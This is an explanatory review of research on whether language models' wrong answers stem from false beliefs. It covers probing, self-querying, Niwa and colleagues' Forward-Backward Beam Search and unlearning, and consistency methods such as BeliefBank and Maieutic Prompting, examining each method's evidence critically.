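# Spurious beliefs in language models: false propositions as a cause of wrong answers, and how to identify them

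## What it means for a language model to hold a false belief

A language model may answer yes to the question "Do swallows have gills?" Swallows are birds, so the answer is wrong, and one natural explanation is that the model takes swallows for fish. Its mistake would then have the same structure as a person's honest mistake: fish have gills, swallows are fish, therefore swallows have gills. The inference is valid, but the premise that swallows are fish is false. A spurious belief is a false proposition of this kind, which a model treats as true and which leads it to a wrong answer. Researchers dispute how often wrong answers arise this way. The dispute matters somewhat in practice, because a developer who knew the false premise could try to remove it instead of correcting wrong answers one at a time.

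Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked the question-answering model Macaw whether swallows have gills, and it answered yes. When they put "Swallows are not fish" before the question, it answered no. By their account, this reminder repeated Macaw's own earlier answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, used the same question to illustrate nearly the opposite diagnosis. In their figure, a model combines "fish have gills" with "swallows fly as if swimming" and concludes that swallows are fish. They call this a conceptual example and report no measurement for it. The same wrong answer has therefore been used to illustrate both a failure to apply a true proposition and the use of a false one. What would have to be true for "swallows are fish" to be the reason for the wrong answer?

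### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the text is "New Orleans is in", and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The system picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine these probabilities. In the first phase of training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training after that phase; for chat models it largely consists of rewarding replies that people rate highly. Unlearning is further training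 that makes a chosen text less probable.

Nobody writes down a list of propositions marked true or false in this process. If a model holds that swallows are fish, we can only find that belief in what the model writes or in the numbers it computes along the way. To look for beliefs in those numbers, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes can pick up on something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein examined one set that scored above 80% on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". After they added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a dataset of common facts fell to between 40 and 60%, so those probes were almost certainly not detecting truth.

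The first route, using the model's own words, looks easier because many models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning that comes before the answer. Finding the sentence "swallows are fish" there does not establish that the model believes it. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) points out that a chain of thought may not reflect what the model has stored, and that its steps may not even be valid. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) provides the usual terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that took place, and it can be either without being the other. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default, and fine-tuning on human ratings may even make them less faithful.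 Faithfulness is also hard to test. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

In the swallow example, almost anyone who had to justify the answer "yes" would write "Because swallows are fish," so the explanation's plausibility is very weak evidence of what happened inside the model.

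### Belief, knowledge and guessing

In ordinary philosophical usage, a belief is the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that we need not be thinking about it at the time. As a first approximation, *Belief in the Machine* (2024) defines knowledge as a belief that is true and for which one has adequate evidence or justification. Philosophers still argue over what else knowledge requires, but all sides of this debate accept that it requires truth, so "knowledge" is the wrong word for a false belief that might cause a wrong answer.

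A second reason for using the word "belief" comes from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), which set out to study the beliefs *of* a model rather than the knowledge *in* it. An encyclopedia contains a great deal of knowledge but has no beliefs. Similarly, *Are language models rational?* (2024) observes that people can learn about the world from a model simply because it stores the information, whether or not its internal states amount to knowing anything.

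*Defining Knowledge* (2024) defines belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to the alternatives. High probability alone is not enough, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence, including "swallows are fish". Under this definition, whether a model believes that swallows are fish depends on how its confidence in that proposition compares with its confidence that swallows are birds. The paper also adopts the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that a guess is not a belief. Sartwell used this view to keep lucky guesses from counting as knowledge, but it should apply equally well to unlucky ones. If a model has no information about whether swallows have gills and says yes only because it must answer, it has made an error but does not hold a false belief.

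### The working definition and a stricter one

To measure belief in experiments, researchers often use the working definition that a model believes X if it answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?" (Kassner et al., 2023). In this procedure, called self-querying, they take the model's answer as its belief and the probability of that answer as its confidence.

This definition is easy to apply to any sentence, but it is very permissive. A model with a habit of saying yes would count as believing both that swallows are fish and that they are not. Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is a simplification. It rests on the idea that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as if the proposition were true. They also mention a stricter version that requires the model to say yes to the proposition's paraphrases and implications as well.

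By the stricter definition, a model that believes swallows are fish should also agree that the swallow is a kind of fish, tend to say that swallows have fins and live in water, and leave swallows out of a page about garden birds. A model that says yes to "Are swallows fish?" but handles the other cases correctly believes the proposition by the working definition, but barely believes it by the stricter one. Some inconsistency is acceptable, since implications have exceptions and a model may reason badly from what it believes. For this reason, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) describes degrees to which a system acts as if it believed something. Early models did poorly even with this allowance. Hase and colleagues found paraphrase consistency under 70% in models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by present standards.

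Larger models can fail the stricter test by using a proposition in one task and rejecting it in another. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on documents that presuppose an inverse-cube law of gravity (the true law is inverse-square). The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find what was wrong in a text that stated the same law, it correctly identified the law as false. Either task alone would have given a clear answer about whether the model believed the law, but the two answers conflict. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) makes the general point that question answering gives only a limited view of a model's beliefs.

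The amount of information that a model's stated beliefs leave out seems to depend on the model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation had them make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the relevant information the model had, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions would not help predict who was ill. The decisions did help, so the models had information that their stated beliefs left out, though the strongest models' stated beliefs left out little.

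Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put the matter the other way round and asked whether one number per case could predict everything a model does about that case. They collected 16 different responses on each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Their statistical model assigns to each case a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, and supposes that the chance of a given yes-or-no decision *a* follows

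logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α and β are constants for that type of decision. The equation is deliberately rigid: as *z* rises, a given type of decision can only become steadily more likely or steadily less likely. They inferred *z* from some of the responses and predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time; for weaker models they did much less well.

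These results suggest that self-querying is a reasonable first way to measure belief in strong models, since their stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of *z*. But the results concern uncertain facts about particular patients and players, so applying them to settled general propositions, like the one about swallows, requires a further inference. For small models, the subjects of many experiments in the belief literature, a single "yes" is weak evidence that the model believes the proposition.

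### Held, false and used

For a candidate proposition such as "swallows are fish" to explain the wrong answer to the question about gills, the model must hold it, which in practice means affirming it outside that question. The proposition must also be false, and the model must use it in reaching the answer, so that the answer would normally have been different without it.

The last of these conditions, that the model uses the proposition, is the easiest to forget. Niwa and colleagues write *B* for the set of all propositions a model considers true, and *B*ₓ→ᵧ for the much smaller set that contributes to producing the answer *y* to the question *x*. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise make use one of their four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief, along with accuracy, coherence, and uniformity across subjects. In their toy example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk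 in the rain. The experimenter then shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the proposition.

A model can hold a false belief that does not cause its wrong answer. If a model affirms "swallows are fish" whenever anyone asks, its wrong answer about whether swallows have gills might still come from something else, such as a loose association between words. An investigator searching the model's beliefs for the cause would quickly find "swallows are fish" and wrongly conclude that it caused the error, even though deleting the belief would not change the answer.

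A model may answer that swallows have gills and only then add "because swallows are fish". *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. So in most of these cases the model did not hold the claim, and the claim could not have produced the answer because it came afterwards. The first condition can fail on its own only if the false claim comes before the answer. For example, a model might write "swallows are fish" in its chain of thought, conclude that swallows have gills, and still deny that they are fish in a fresh conversation. Its answer then depends on a false claim that it does not otherwise accept.

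The remaining case is Macaw's. As Kassner and colleagues read it, the model affirms the true proposition that swallows are not fish but fails to use it when answering. There is no false belief to remove, and a reminder of the true one helps. However, the same figure caption gives "a swallow is a fish" as a belief that a separate correcting program flips. If Macaw affirmed that at any point, the reminder may have overridden a false belief instead of reviving a true one, and the answer would have changed from yes to no in either case. A model can also use a true proposition and still go wrong by drawing a bad inference from it. For example, it might infer from "swallows fly as if swimming" that swallows have gills, without ever classing them as fish.

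### Rival accounts of wrong answers

Researchers disagree about which of these situations is most common. Niwa and colleagues hypothesise that errors often stem from spurious beliefs, which they look for by having the model fill in an explanation for its own wrong answer. Kassner and colleagues (2023) focus on contradictions among the things a model affirms, which a separate program can find and repair. Another view is that errors come from associations between words and from faulty procedures, not from false propositions. Others hold that the model often has the truth stored but does not use it when it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat many false statements as guesses, which training and evaluation reward over admissions of uncertainty. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue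 that even if models have degrees of confidence, the techniques researchers use to assess them may not measure them accurately.

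## The view that wrong answers rest on false propositions

Niwa and colleagues hypothesise that many of language models' wrong answers stem from spurious beliefs, but they don't say how many. In the abstract of the published version, they attribute models' errors to spurious beliefs without the qualification "many". That claim is much stronger because it excludes other causes, such as guesses, bad inferences or loose associations between words. The weaker claim is fairer to test because it needs only a good number of clear cases.

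The hypothesis affects how we describe existing repair methods. "Knowledge editing" techniques change a model's parameters so that it gives a different answer about some fact. Niwa and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, these techniques edit beliefs, since what the model had stored may have been false.

### The belief space

The formal version starts from *S*, the set of all propositions that natural language can express. A function Γ gives each proposition the value True if the model considers it true, and False otherwise. The belief space is then the set of propositions with the value True:

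*B* = { *b* in *S* : Γ(*b*) = True }.

This definition is coarser than the ones based on confidence. Γ has only two values, so it assigns False both to propositions the model rejects and to propositions on which it has no view. The definition also allows contradictions, because Γ can assign True to both "swallows are fish" and "swallows are birds". It doesn't specify how to calculate Γ, either. Self-querying would be one way, and Niwa and colleagues take their definition of belief from researchers who used it, but their own procedure never calculates Γ.

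When the model receives a question *x*, it supposedly draws on some subset *B*ₓ of its beliefs and gives the answer that is most probable in the light of them:

*y*\* = arg max over *y* of *P*(*y* | *x*, *B*ₓ).

The beliefs that contribute to the answer form the still smaller set *B*ₓ→ᵧ. For the question about gills, *B*ₓ might contain "swallows are fish", "fish have gills" and "swallows migrate", while *B*ₓ→ᵧ would contain only the first two.

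This equation is an idealisation. A network doesn't receive a list of beliefs alongside the question, and nobody can read *B*ₓ from its parameters or remove one belief without changing the others. The formalism defines what it would mean for an error to rest on a false belief, but finding such a belief requires another method.

Niwa and colleagues add that true beliefs lead to correct answers, and spurious ones to incorrect answers, "in many cases". There are exceptions. A model could reach a right answer from a false premise, for example by reasoning that swallows are bats and bats have no gills, so swallows have no gills. A model could also reach a wrong answer by reasoning badly from true beliefs. A wrong answer is therefore some evidence of a false belief, but how much depends on how often models make such reasoning errors.

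### How true text could produce a false belief

If the training text repeats a popular misconception, the model may adopt it, and Niwa and colleagues would call the result an explicit belief. They are mainly interested in implicit beliefs, which the model forms by combining pieces of information or by analogy. Both pieces of information in their swallow example are acceptable, since fish do have gills and someone might well write that swallows fly as if swimming. The falsehood appears only when the model combines them. A model could therefore come to believe something false even if every sentence in its training text were true.

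The step from "swallows fly as if swimming" to "swallows are fish" is a bad inference, so an implicit spurious belief is itself the product of faulty reasoning. The hypothesis therefore still involves bad reasoning, but at an earlier stage. It differs from the view that models simply reason badly because it claims that the result of the inference persists. There is a belief to find and remove if the model formed "swallows are fish" during training and now relies on it whenever swallows come up, but not if it makes the same poor inference afresh each time it is asked the question.

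Niwa and colleagues support the possibility of implicit beliefs by citing earlier evidence that models can combine facts scattered across their training documents. They worked with three open models of about 7 billion parameters each, OLMo, Pythia and RedPajama, and searched each model's training text. They drew questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, and from two sets of multiple-choice science questions, SciQ and OpenBookQA. To elicit beliefs, they used only questions whose wording and correct answer both occurred in the training text, which left about 70,000 from HotpotQA, 9,000 from SciQ and 3,000 from OpenBookQA.

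The models still missed between 5.5% and 13.1% of these questions, depending on the model and the collection. OLMo made roughly 4,800 errors on HotpotQA, 500 on SciQ and 240 on OpenBookQA. None of these errors can be explained by the correct answer being absent from the training text, which slightly supports the hypothesis by ruling out one kind of ignorance. But a model may not retain a sentence it was trained on, or may retain it and fail to use it, so the errors may not involve any false belief.

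### Filling in the blank

Niwa and colleagues object that self-querying, the usual method for identifying a model's beliefs, doesn't show which beliefs the model used for a given answer. They are right, because a model can hold a belief without using it.

Their alternative is to have the model explain the answer. They put the question first, then this template, with the answer at the end:

"The concise fact to solve the problem is that \_\_\_\_. Therefore, the answer is ..."

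The model fills in the blank. The template uses the word "fact" because the model treats a proposition it believes as a fact. For a question the model missed, they use the template twice, once ending with the model's wrong answer, which produces the candidate spurious belief, and once ending with the correct answer, which produces a "true belief" that they later train the model to favour.

A language model writes from left to right, which makes this kind of blank awkward to fill. Left to itself, a model might well continue "The concise fact to solve the problem is that" with "swallows are birds". But then comes "Therefore, the answer is yes", which doesn't follow. The text in the blank has to suit what comes before it and also lead to what comes after. Niwa and colleagues therefore look for the explanation *b* that maximises a product of two probabilities:

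*P*(*y*, *b* | *x*) = *P*(*b* | *x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *b*).

Here *x* stands for everything before the blank and *y* for everything after it. The forward factor, *P*(*b* | *x*), is the probability that the model would write the explanation after the question. The backward factor, *P*(*y* | *x*, *b*), is the probability that the given answer would then follow.

By the rules of probability, the same product also equals *P*(*y* | *x*) · *P*(*b* | *x*, *y*). Since *P*(*y* | *x*) is the same for every explanation, the explanation that maximises the product is the most probable one given both the question and the answer. In other words, it is the sentence most likely to appear between them in a text that opens with the question and closes with the answer. Finding it is a matter of judging which text is plausible, so a good predictor of text could do this even for a conclusion that it would never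 have reached itself.

### Forward-Backward Beam Search

There are too many possible sentences to score them all, so the method has to search. The usual choice is beam search, which builds several partial sentences in parallel. At each step it extends them with likely next tokens and keeps only the most probable results. Because it keeps several, it can recover when the most probable first word leads to improbable sentences. But it scores only the words already written, so it may discard an explanation that begins improbably, even if that explanation would lead directly to the required answer.

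Forward-Backward Beam Search (FBBS) adds a look ahead. At each step the search takes the *n* most probable next tokens; Niwa and colleagues use *n* = 8. For each of these tokens, the model quickly completes the text by always taking the most probable continuation, and the search measures how probable the required answer is. It then combines the two measurements into a score for each candidate, keeps the best *m* = 4, and moves on to the next token. The score is

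*score* = λ · log *P*(forward) + (1 − λ) · log *P*(backward),

where the forward probability is that of the new token and the backward probability is that of the answer. The weight λ depends on *t*, the position of the token in the explanation, and on *T*, the length of the text that the model generated when looking ahead:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(α(2*t*/*T* − 1))).

Suppose the question is whether swallows have gills, the required answer is "yes", and the explanation so far is "swallows are". The next word is the third of an expected ten, so λ is about 0.53. To keep the example short, suppose also that the search considers three words and keeps two. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

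| Next word | Forward probability | Backward probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.40 | 0.01 | −2.65 |
| small | 0.10 | 0.03 | −2.87 |
| fish | 0.02 | 0.60 | −2.31 |

Ordinary beam search would keep "birds" and "small" and drop "fish". FBBS keeps "fish" and "birds" and ranks "fish" first, because "fish" makes the answer "yes" much more likely. On their conference poster, Niwa and colleagues illustrate the same choice with their own made-up scores of −1.4 for "fish" and −2.5 for "birds".

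In the invented example, the model gave "birds" twenty times the probability of "fish". If belief is high confidence relative to the alternatives, the model seems to believe that swallows are birds. Yet the search ranks "swallows are fish" first as the belief behind the answer. The calculation is correct, because the method allows the required answer to outweigh the model's preference for "birds". So a sentence can win the search without belonging to the belief space *B*, and the model may even reject it. How often this happens with real questions depends on the forward probabilities of the winning explanations, which Niwa and colleagues don't report.

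They intended the weight λ to change as the explanation grows, so that the forward score would count for more at the beginning, to keep the text coherent, and the backward score would count for more towards the end. But λ changes little at the setting they chose, α = 0.3. For a ten-token explanation, it is about 0.56 at the first token, 0.50 at the fifth and 0.43 at the tenth. They also tried 0.5 and 0.7 and picked 0.3 by its performance on a separate set of questions, but even 0.7 would only take λ from 0.64 to 0.33. Moving nearly all the weight from the forward score to the backward score would need an α of around 5, which takes λ from 0.98 to 0.01.

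With equal weights, the score ranks candidates exactly as the product of the two probabilities does. A small α therefore keeps the search close to its stated aim, so the small shift isn't necessarily a defect. But it means that the answer influences the explanation from the first word, and that the search never mainly follows what the model would have written without having to justify "yes". In the invented example, "fish" stays ahead of "birds" with both the first token's weight and the last token's.

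The look-ahead takes a lot of computation, as Niwa and colleagues acknowledge. With eight candidates at each of ten steps, a single explanation already requires 80 trial completions.

At the end of the search, Niwa and colleagues take the highest-scoring explanation as the belief to unlearn, although their formalism allows for a set of contributing beliefs. In the revised version of the paper, they tried up to 16 explanations per question and found no steady improvement beyond one or four. They conclude that the top explanation captures the most important information in the belief space. But beam search often returns near-copies of its best sentence, and if that happened here, the other 15 explanations would have added little even if the top one missed something important.

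### The gyrfalcon in the Sahara

Niwa and colleagues give one real example of an elicited belief in full. In an OpenBookQA question about which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara, the options are a koala bear, a horned viper, a gyrfalcon and a sloth. The right answer is the horned viper, but OLMo chose the gyrfalcon, a large Arctic falcon. The belief FBBS produced by filling in the blank was that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and well adapted to blending into the Sahara's sandy terrain.

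Niwa and colleagues compare this with the result of training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training texts most influenced an output. The version they used, UnTrac-Inv, makes the model unlearn the question and its answer, then measures how this changes the model's predictions of various training texts. For the gyrfalcon answer, it returned the sentence "a desert environment contains very little food", which doesn't help explain why OLMo chose a falcon. They conclude that their own method pinpoints the faulty reasoning more accurately.

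The elicited sentence reads as the better explanation, but the comparison was uneven. Searching the whole training text would have taken too much computation, so the attribution method could select only from the pool of evidence supplied with the question collections. Niwa and colleagues argue that this restriction did not harm the method, because the pool is of high quality and contains the knowledge relevant to the questions. That seems reasonable for tracing correct answers, but a pool of facts chosen to support correct answers is unlikely to contain the source of a wrong one. If OLMo's training text included a page about falconry in Arabia, the attribution method could not have returned it. FBBS, meanwhile, could generate any sentence and had the answer "gyrfalcon" to work towards.

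Another difficulty is that the second of the elicited sentence's two claims, that gyrfalcons blend into the sands of the Sahara, nearly repeats the answer. An answer always strongly supports itself, so the backward score tends to favour explanations that restate it. The simplified swallow example on the poster has the same problem, since Niwa and colleagues give "Swallows have gills" as the spurious belief behind the answer that swallows have gills. A model that answers yes to "Do swallows have gills?" does believe this by the working definition, but the belief is the error itself. To explain the error, we would need a separate proposition that implies the answer.

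The claim about the Middle East is a better candidate. It is distinct from the answer, it is false, since gyrfalcons live in the Arctic, and it would help explain why OLMo associated the gyrfalcon with deserts. If OLMo holds this belief, it should also tend to place gyrfalcons in hot countries in answers to questions unrelated to camouflage. Niwa and colleagues remark on their poster that falcons bring to mind deserts and the Middle East. This is quite plausible, but an association between "falcon" and "desert" could have made "gyrfalcon" the most probable option even if OLMo held no belief about where gyrfalcons live.

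### Overlap with the training text

If implicit beliefs are common, the elicited sentences should often contain claims that aren't in the training text. Niwa and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of each sentence's wording occurs in the model's training text. They used a search engine for *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) to find the longest matches. Between 20.1% and 32.3% of the wording of the spurious beliefs matched, depending on the model and the question collection.

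A low overlap with the training text could simply mean that the model had reworded something it had read. To check this, Niwa and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 paraphrase the training evidence that UnTrac-Inv had picked out. The original evidence matches the training text completely because it comes from there, and the paraphrases still overlapped with that text by roughly 55 to 80%. The elicited beliefs overlapped much less, so Niwa and colleagues conclude that the model newly constructed this information rather than memorising or rewording training text.

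The comparison makes simple copying unlikely. If OLMo had been repeating stock sentences about gyrfalcons, its explanations should have overlapped with the training text much more than they did. But a "newly constructed" proposition may be one the model formed during training and stored, in which case it had an implicit belief before anyone asked the question. Or the model may have composed the sentence on the spot because the template required a reason for the answer "gyrfalcon". A sentence composed on the spot would also overlap little with the training text, so the low figures fit both readings equally well, and only the first reading supports the hypothesis.

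*N*-gram overlap also measures shared wording, so it can miss sentences that assert the same proposition in different words. The paraphrases only partly deal with this. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were rewording evidence sentences, some of them as short and general as the one about food in deserts, which are hard to reword without using other common phrases. A longer and more specific sentence about gyrfalcons, the Middle East and the Sahara is less likely to match anything, even if the training text contains the same claims in other words. Pythia had the lowest overlap of the three models for the elicited beliefs on every question collection, and also for the paraphrases by GPT-4, which suggests that the overlap partly reflects the training text and not the nature of the beliefs.

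FBBS also produces explanations for correct answers, which would have been a more informative baseline, but Niwa and colleagues report no overlap figures for them. If these true explanations also overlapped with the training text by about 25%, the low figure would just be typical of sentences that the models write in this template. If they overlapped much more, that would be some reason to think that false explanations have a different origin. Either way, the analysis covers only explanations of errors, so its heading, that most beliefs in the model are newly formed, is rather too broad.

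### Are the elicited propositions held, false and used?

There is more direct evidence about whether the elicited propositions are false than about the other conditions. The method doesn't check this. It labels an explanation "spurious" if the answer at the end of the template is wrong, regardless of the explanation's content, so the label would have been the same if the model had filled in the blank with "swallows fly as if swimming".

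Niwa and colleagues left human evaluation for future work in the first version of their paper, but the revised version includes a manual evaluation of 300 explanations from OLMo, 50 spurious and 50 true for each of three question collections. Raters scored each explanation from 0 to 3 for consistency, correctness, conciseness and completeness. The true explanations averaged at least 2.3. The spurious explanations scored less than half as high as the true ones on correctness.

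The spurious explanations are much less accurate on average, and many of them are presumably false. But we can't tell from an average how many are false outright, or how many are true statements from which the wrong answer doesn't follow. We should also expect low correctness scores even if the model never relied on these propositions, because a sentence that supports a false answer well is usually false itself.

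There is much less evidence that the models *hold* these propositions. Niwa and colleagues do not report any self-queries, in which a model is asked whether the sentences elicited from it are true. They could easily have asked OLMo, in a fresh conversation without the question about camouflage, whether it agrees with the claim about gyrfalcons and the Middle East. A single "yes" would be weak evidence for models of this size, so it would be better to compare the model's confidence in that claim with its confidence in the same claim about the Arctic.

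The template makes this gap serious because it yields a reason for any answer. If the template ends with "a koala bear", the model might write that koalas have grey-brown fur that matches desert rock. If it ends with "a sloth", the model might write that sloths move too slowly for predators to notice them against the sand. OLMo chose only one of the four animals, so at most one of these explanations could describe what led to its choice, yet all of them would read about equally well. Niwa and colleagues do not report whether the explanation for the model's actual answer has a much higher forward probability than explanations for wrong answers it didn't give.

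Niwa and colleagues' own procedure has a similar problem. In the first version of the paper, they apply the method to questions that the model got wrong, and they elicit "true beliefs" by putting the correct answer at the end of the template. But the model never produced that answer, so no beliefs contributed to it. FBBS can at best return an explanation of how the model *could* have reached the right answer. If the same search produces sensible explanations for answers that the model never gave, a sensible explanation for an answer that it did give is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

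The forward factor makes the elicited sentence some evidence about what OLMo associates with gyrfalcons. Out of all the sentences that might justify "gyrfalcon", the search found one to which OLMo gave a fairly high probability, and a model with different training might have produced a different justification. The evidence would be a good deal stronger if OLMo produced the false proposition before it was given any answer to justify. For example, it might continue "The concise fact to solve the problem is that" with the claim about the Middle East, and then choose the gyrfalcon. Niwa and colleagues did run a search that uses only the forward score, but they compared it with FBBS by the models' accuracy after unlearning, and don't say how often its explanations led to the models' original errors.

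The backward score measures how strongly an explanation supports the answer when the explanation is written into the prompt, so it doesn't test whether the model used that proposition when it made its original error. A model that correctly classes swallows as birds may still answer yes after reading "swallows are fish", just as a person would in an exercise that began "Suppose that swallows are fish". A high backward score therefore shows only that reading the sentence would be enough to produce the answer. The models in these experiments originally answered from the question alone, without reading or writing an explanation, so the proposition would have had to act through the parameters.

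The main evidence that the models use the elicited sentences when answering is therefore indirect. Accuracy on new questions rose after Niwa and colleagues trained the models against those sentences and in favour of the true ones.

### A later test with irrelevant sentences

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui later worked with several colleagues to study how far such changes after unlearning can be trusted. Their paper, *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026), examines a test that Tutek and colleagues proposed in 2025. In the test, a model first writes out its reasoning. The researchers then make it unlearn one step and check whether this changes the answer it gives directly, without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they infer that the model had stored the content of that step and that its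 answer depended on it.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues added a control in which the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence instead of the real reasoning step. The sentence was of similar length and came from elsewhere in the same question collection. With LLaMA-3 8B, which is about the same size as the models in the 2025 experiments, unlearning real steps changed 36.3% of the model's answers on average, while unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 22.1%. For example, the model's answer to a question about which object refracts light changed after it unlearned the step about eyeglasses, but also after it unlearned a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

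This experiment used reasoning steps the model had written itself, and it did not test FBBS. It also counted changed answers, whereas the 2025 experiments counted correct ones, and a random disturbance is less likely to make an answer correct than to change it. Still, removing a proposition unrelated to the question produced about three fifths of the apparent effect of removing a relevant one. The 2025 experiments compared unlearning the elicited beliefs with unlearning wrong answers and training evidence, but not with unlearning explanations taken at random from other questions.

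## The view that wrong answers come from contradictions among beliefs

A contradiction is easier to find than a single false belief, especially for a program with no list of facts to check against. If a model labels both "swallows are fish" and "no swallow is a fish" as true, we know at least one is false even if we know nothing about swallows. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups built systems on this idea. They treated a wrong answer as a local conflict in a network of propositions, which further questions would expose and a separate program could then repair.

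In their 2021 paper on BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues quote a model that answered that oxygen is colourless, but also that its colour is blue. It then answered that plants produce oxygen and that the gas plants produce is green. Anyone who asked only the last question would have received a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong. The other answers show that the model has gone wrong somewhere, although they don't show where.

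### BeliefBank

BeliefBank stores a model's yes-or-no answers as beliefs. Each belief has a sentence, a label (true or false) and the model's confidence from 0 to 1, for example "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. BeliefBank also contains weighted rules, called constraints, about which labels are consistent with each other. One constraint is that dogs have tails, and another is that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

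After each batch of questions, a solver revises the beliefs to fit the constraints with the smallest total penalty. Overruling an answer adds a penalty roughly equal to the model's confidence in it, and each broken constraint adds its weight. This is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem, which standard programs can solve. For example, Macaw's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate." Overruling "plant" would have broken many other constraints, because the answers also included "a pine is a tree," so the solver overruled "vertebrate."

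The system can also give feedback by putting three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant before each new question, such as "swallows are not fish." It picks these beliefs either at random or by how strongly they would conflict with a yes or no answer.

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 true and false sentences about 85 animals and plants. They drew 2,612 constraints from two databases of common knowledge, ConceptNet and WordNet. In the table of final results below, F1 combines the share of true sentences that the system accepted with the share of accepted sentences that were true. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs satisfied.

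| System | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random beliefs about the same subject as feedback | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant beliefs as feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Combining the solver with relevant feedback raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6%.

The solver's gain of 16.5 points suggests that contradictions are a good guide to errors, but the experiment was unusually favourable to this approach because nearly all of Macaw's mistakes were in accepting false sentences. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules like "nothing is both a bird and a fish" are very good at removing false sentences of this kind. It is doubtful that Macaw believed all these sentences in any stricter sense,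 since a habit of saying yes would have produced the same answers.

The constraints also brought in knowledge from outside the model. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the test sentences by hand and used the constraints to infer the labels of others, so beliefs that satisfy the constraints tend to match the labels. When the constraints were misleading, the solver introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak constraints involving such traits together led the solver to classify a rat as a cat.

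Random feedback, which doesn't use the constraints, raised F1 by 8.5 points without changing consistency. So Macaw could become considerably more accurate without becoming more consistent. Kassner and colleagues also tried reminders about unrelated subjects, which left F1 at about 72%. Most of the gain therefore came from the reminders' content about the subject, not from the extra text itself.

In another small test, a person corrected all the false beliefs in the memory after the first batch, about six on average. The final F1 was two points higher than the corrections alone could explain. Correcting one false proposition also corrected others that depended on it through the solver's constraints. This looks like what Niwa and colleagues would predict, but Macaw's parameters never changed, so the test doesn't show that Macaw's own answers depended on the corrected beliefs.

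### Explanations for both answers

Writing constraints by hand is only practical for a narrow subject. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) instead has the model generate the relevant propositions. To decide whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, for example, GPT-3 completes both "True, because" and "False, because". The method then treats each explanation as a new statement to explain in both ways. It keeps only lines of explanation that end in a proposition on which GPT-3 is minimally consistent, meaning that it affirms the proposition and denies its negation, or the reverse. A separate small model judges which propositions support or contradict each other, and a MaxSAT solver picks the best combination of true and false labels for them.

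On Com2Sense, a set of common-sense questions, this method got 72.5% right. Asking GPT-3 directly got 58.1%, and taking a majority vote over many sampled explanations got 61.4%.

The method relies on GPT-3's tendency to justify either answer. That tendency was a serious weakness of the fill-in-the-blank method, but it is less of a problem here because Jung and colleagues weigh the explanations against each other and don't need to claim that any of them produced GPT-3's original answer.

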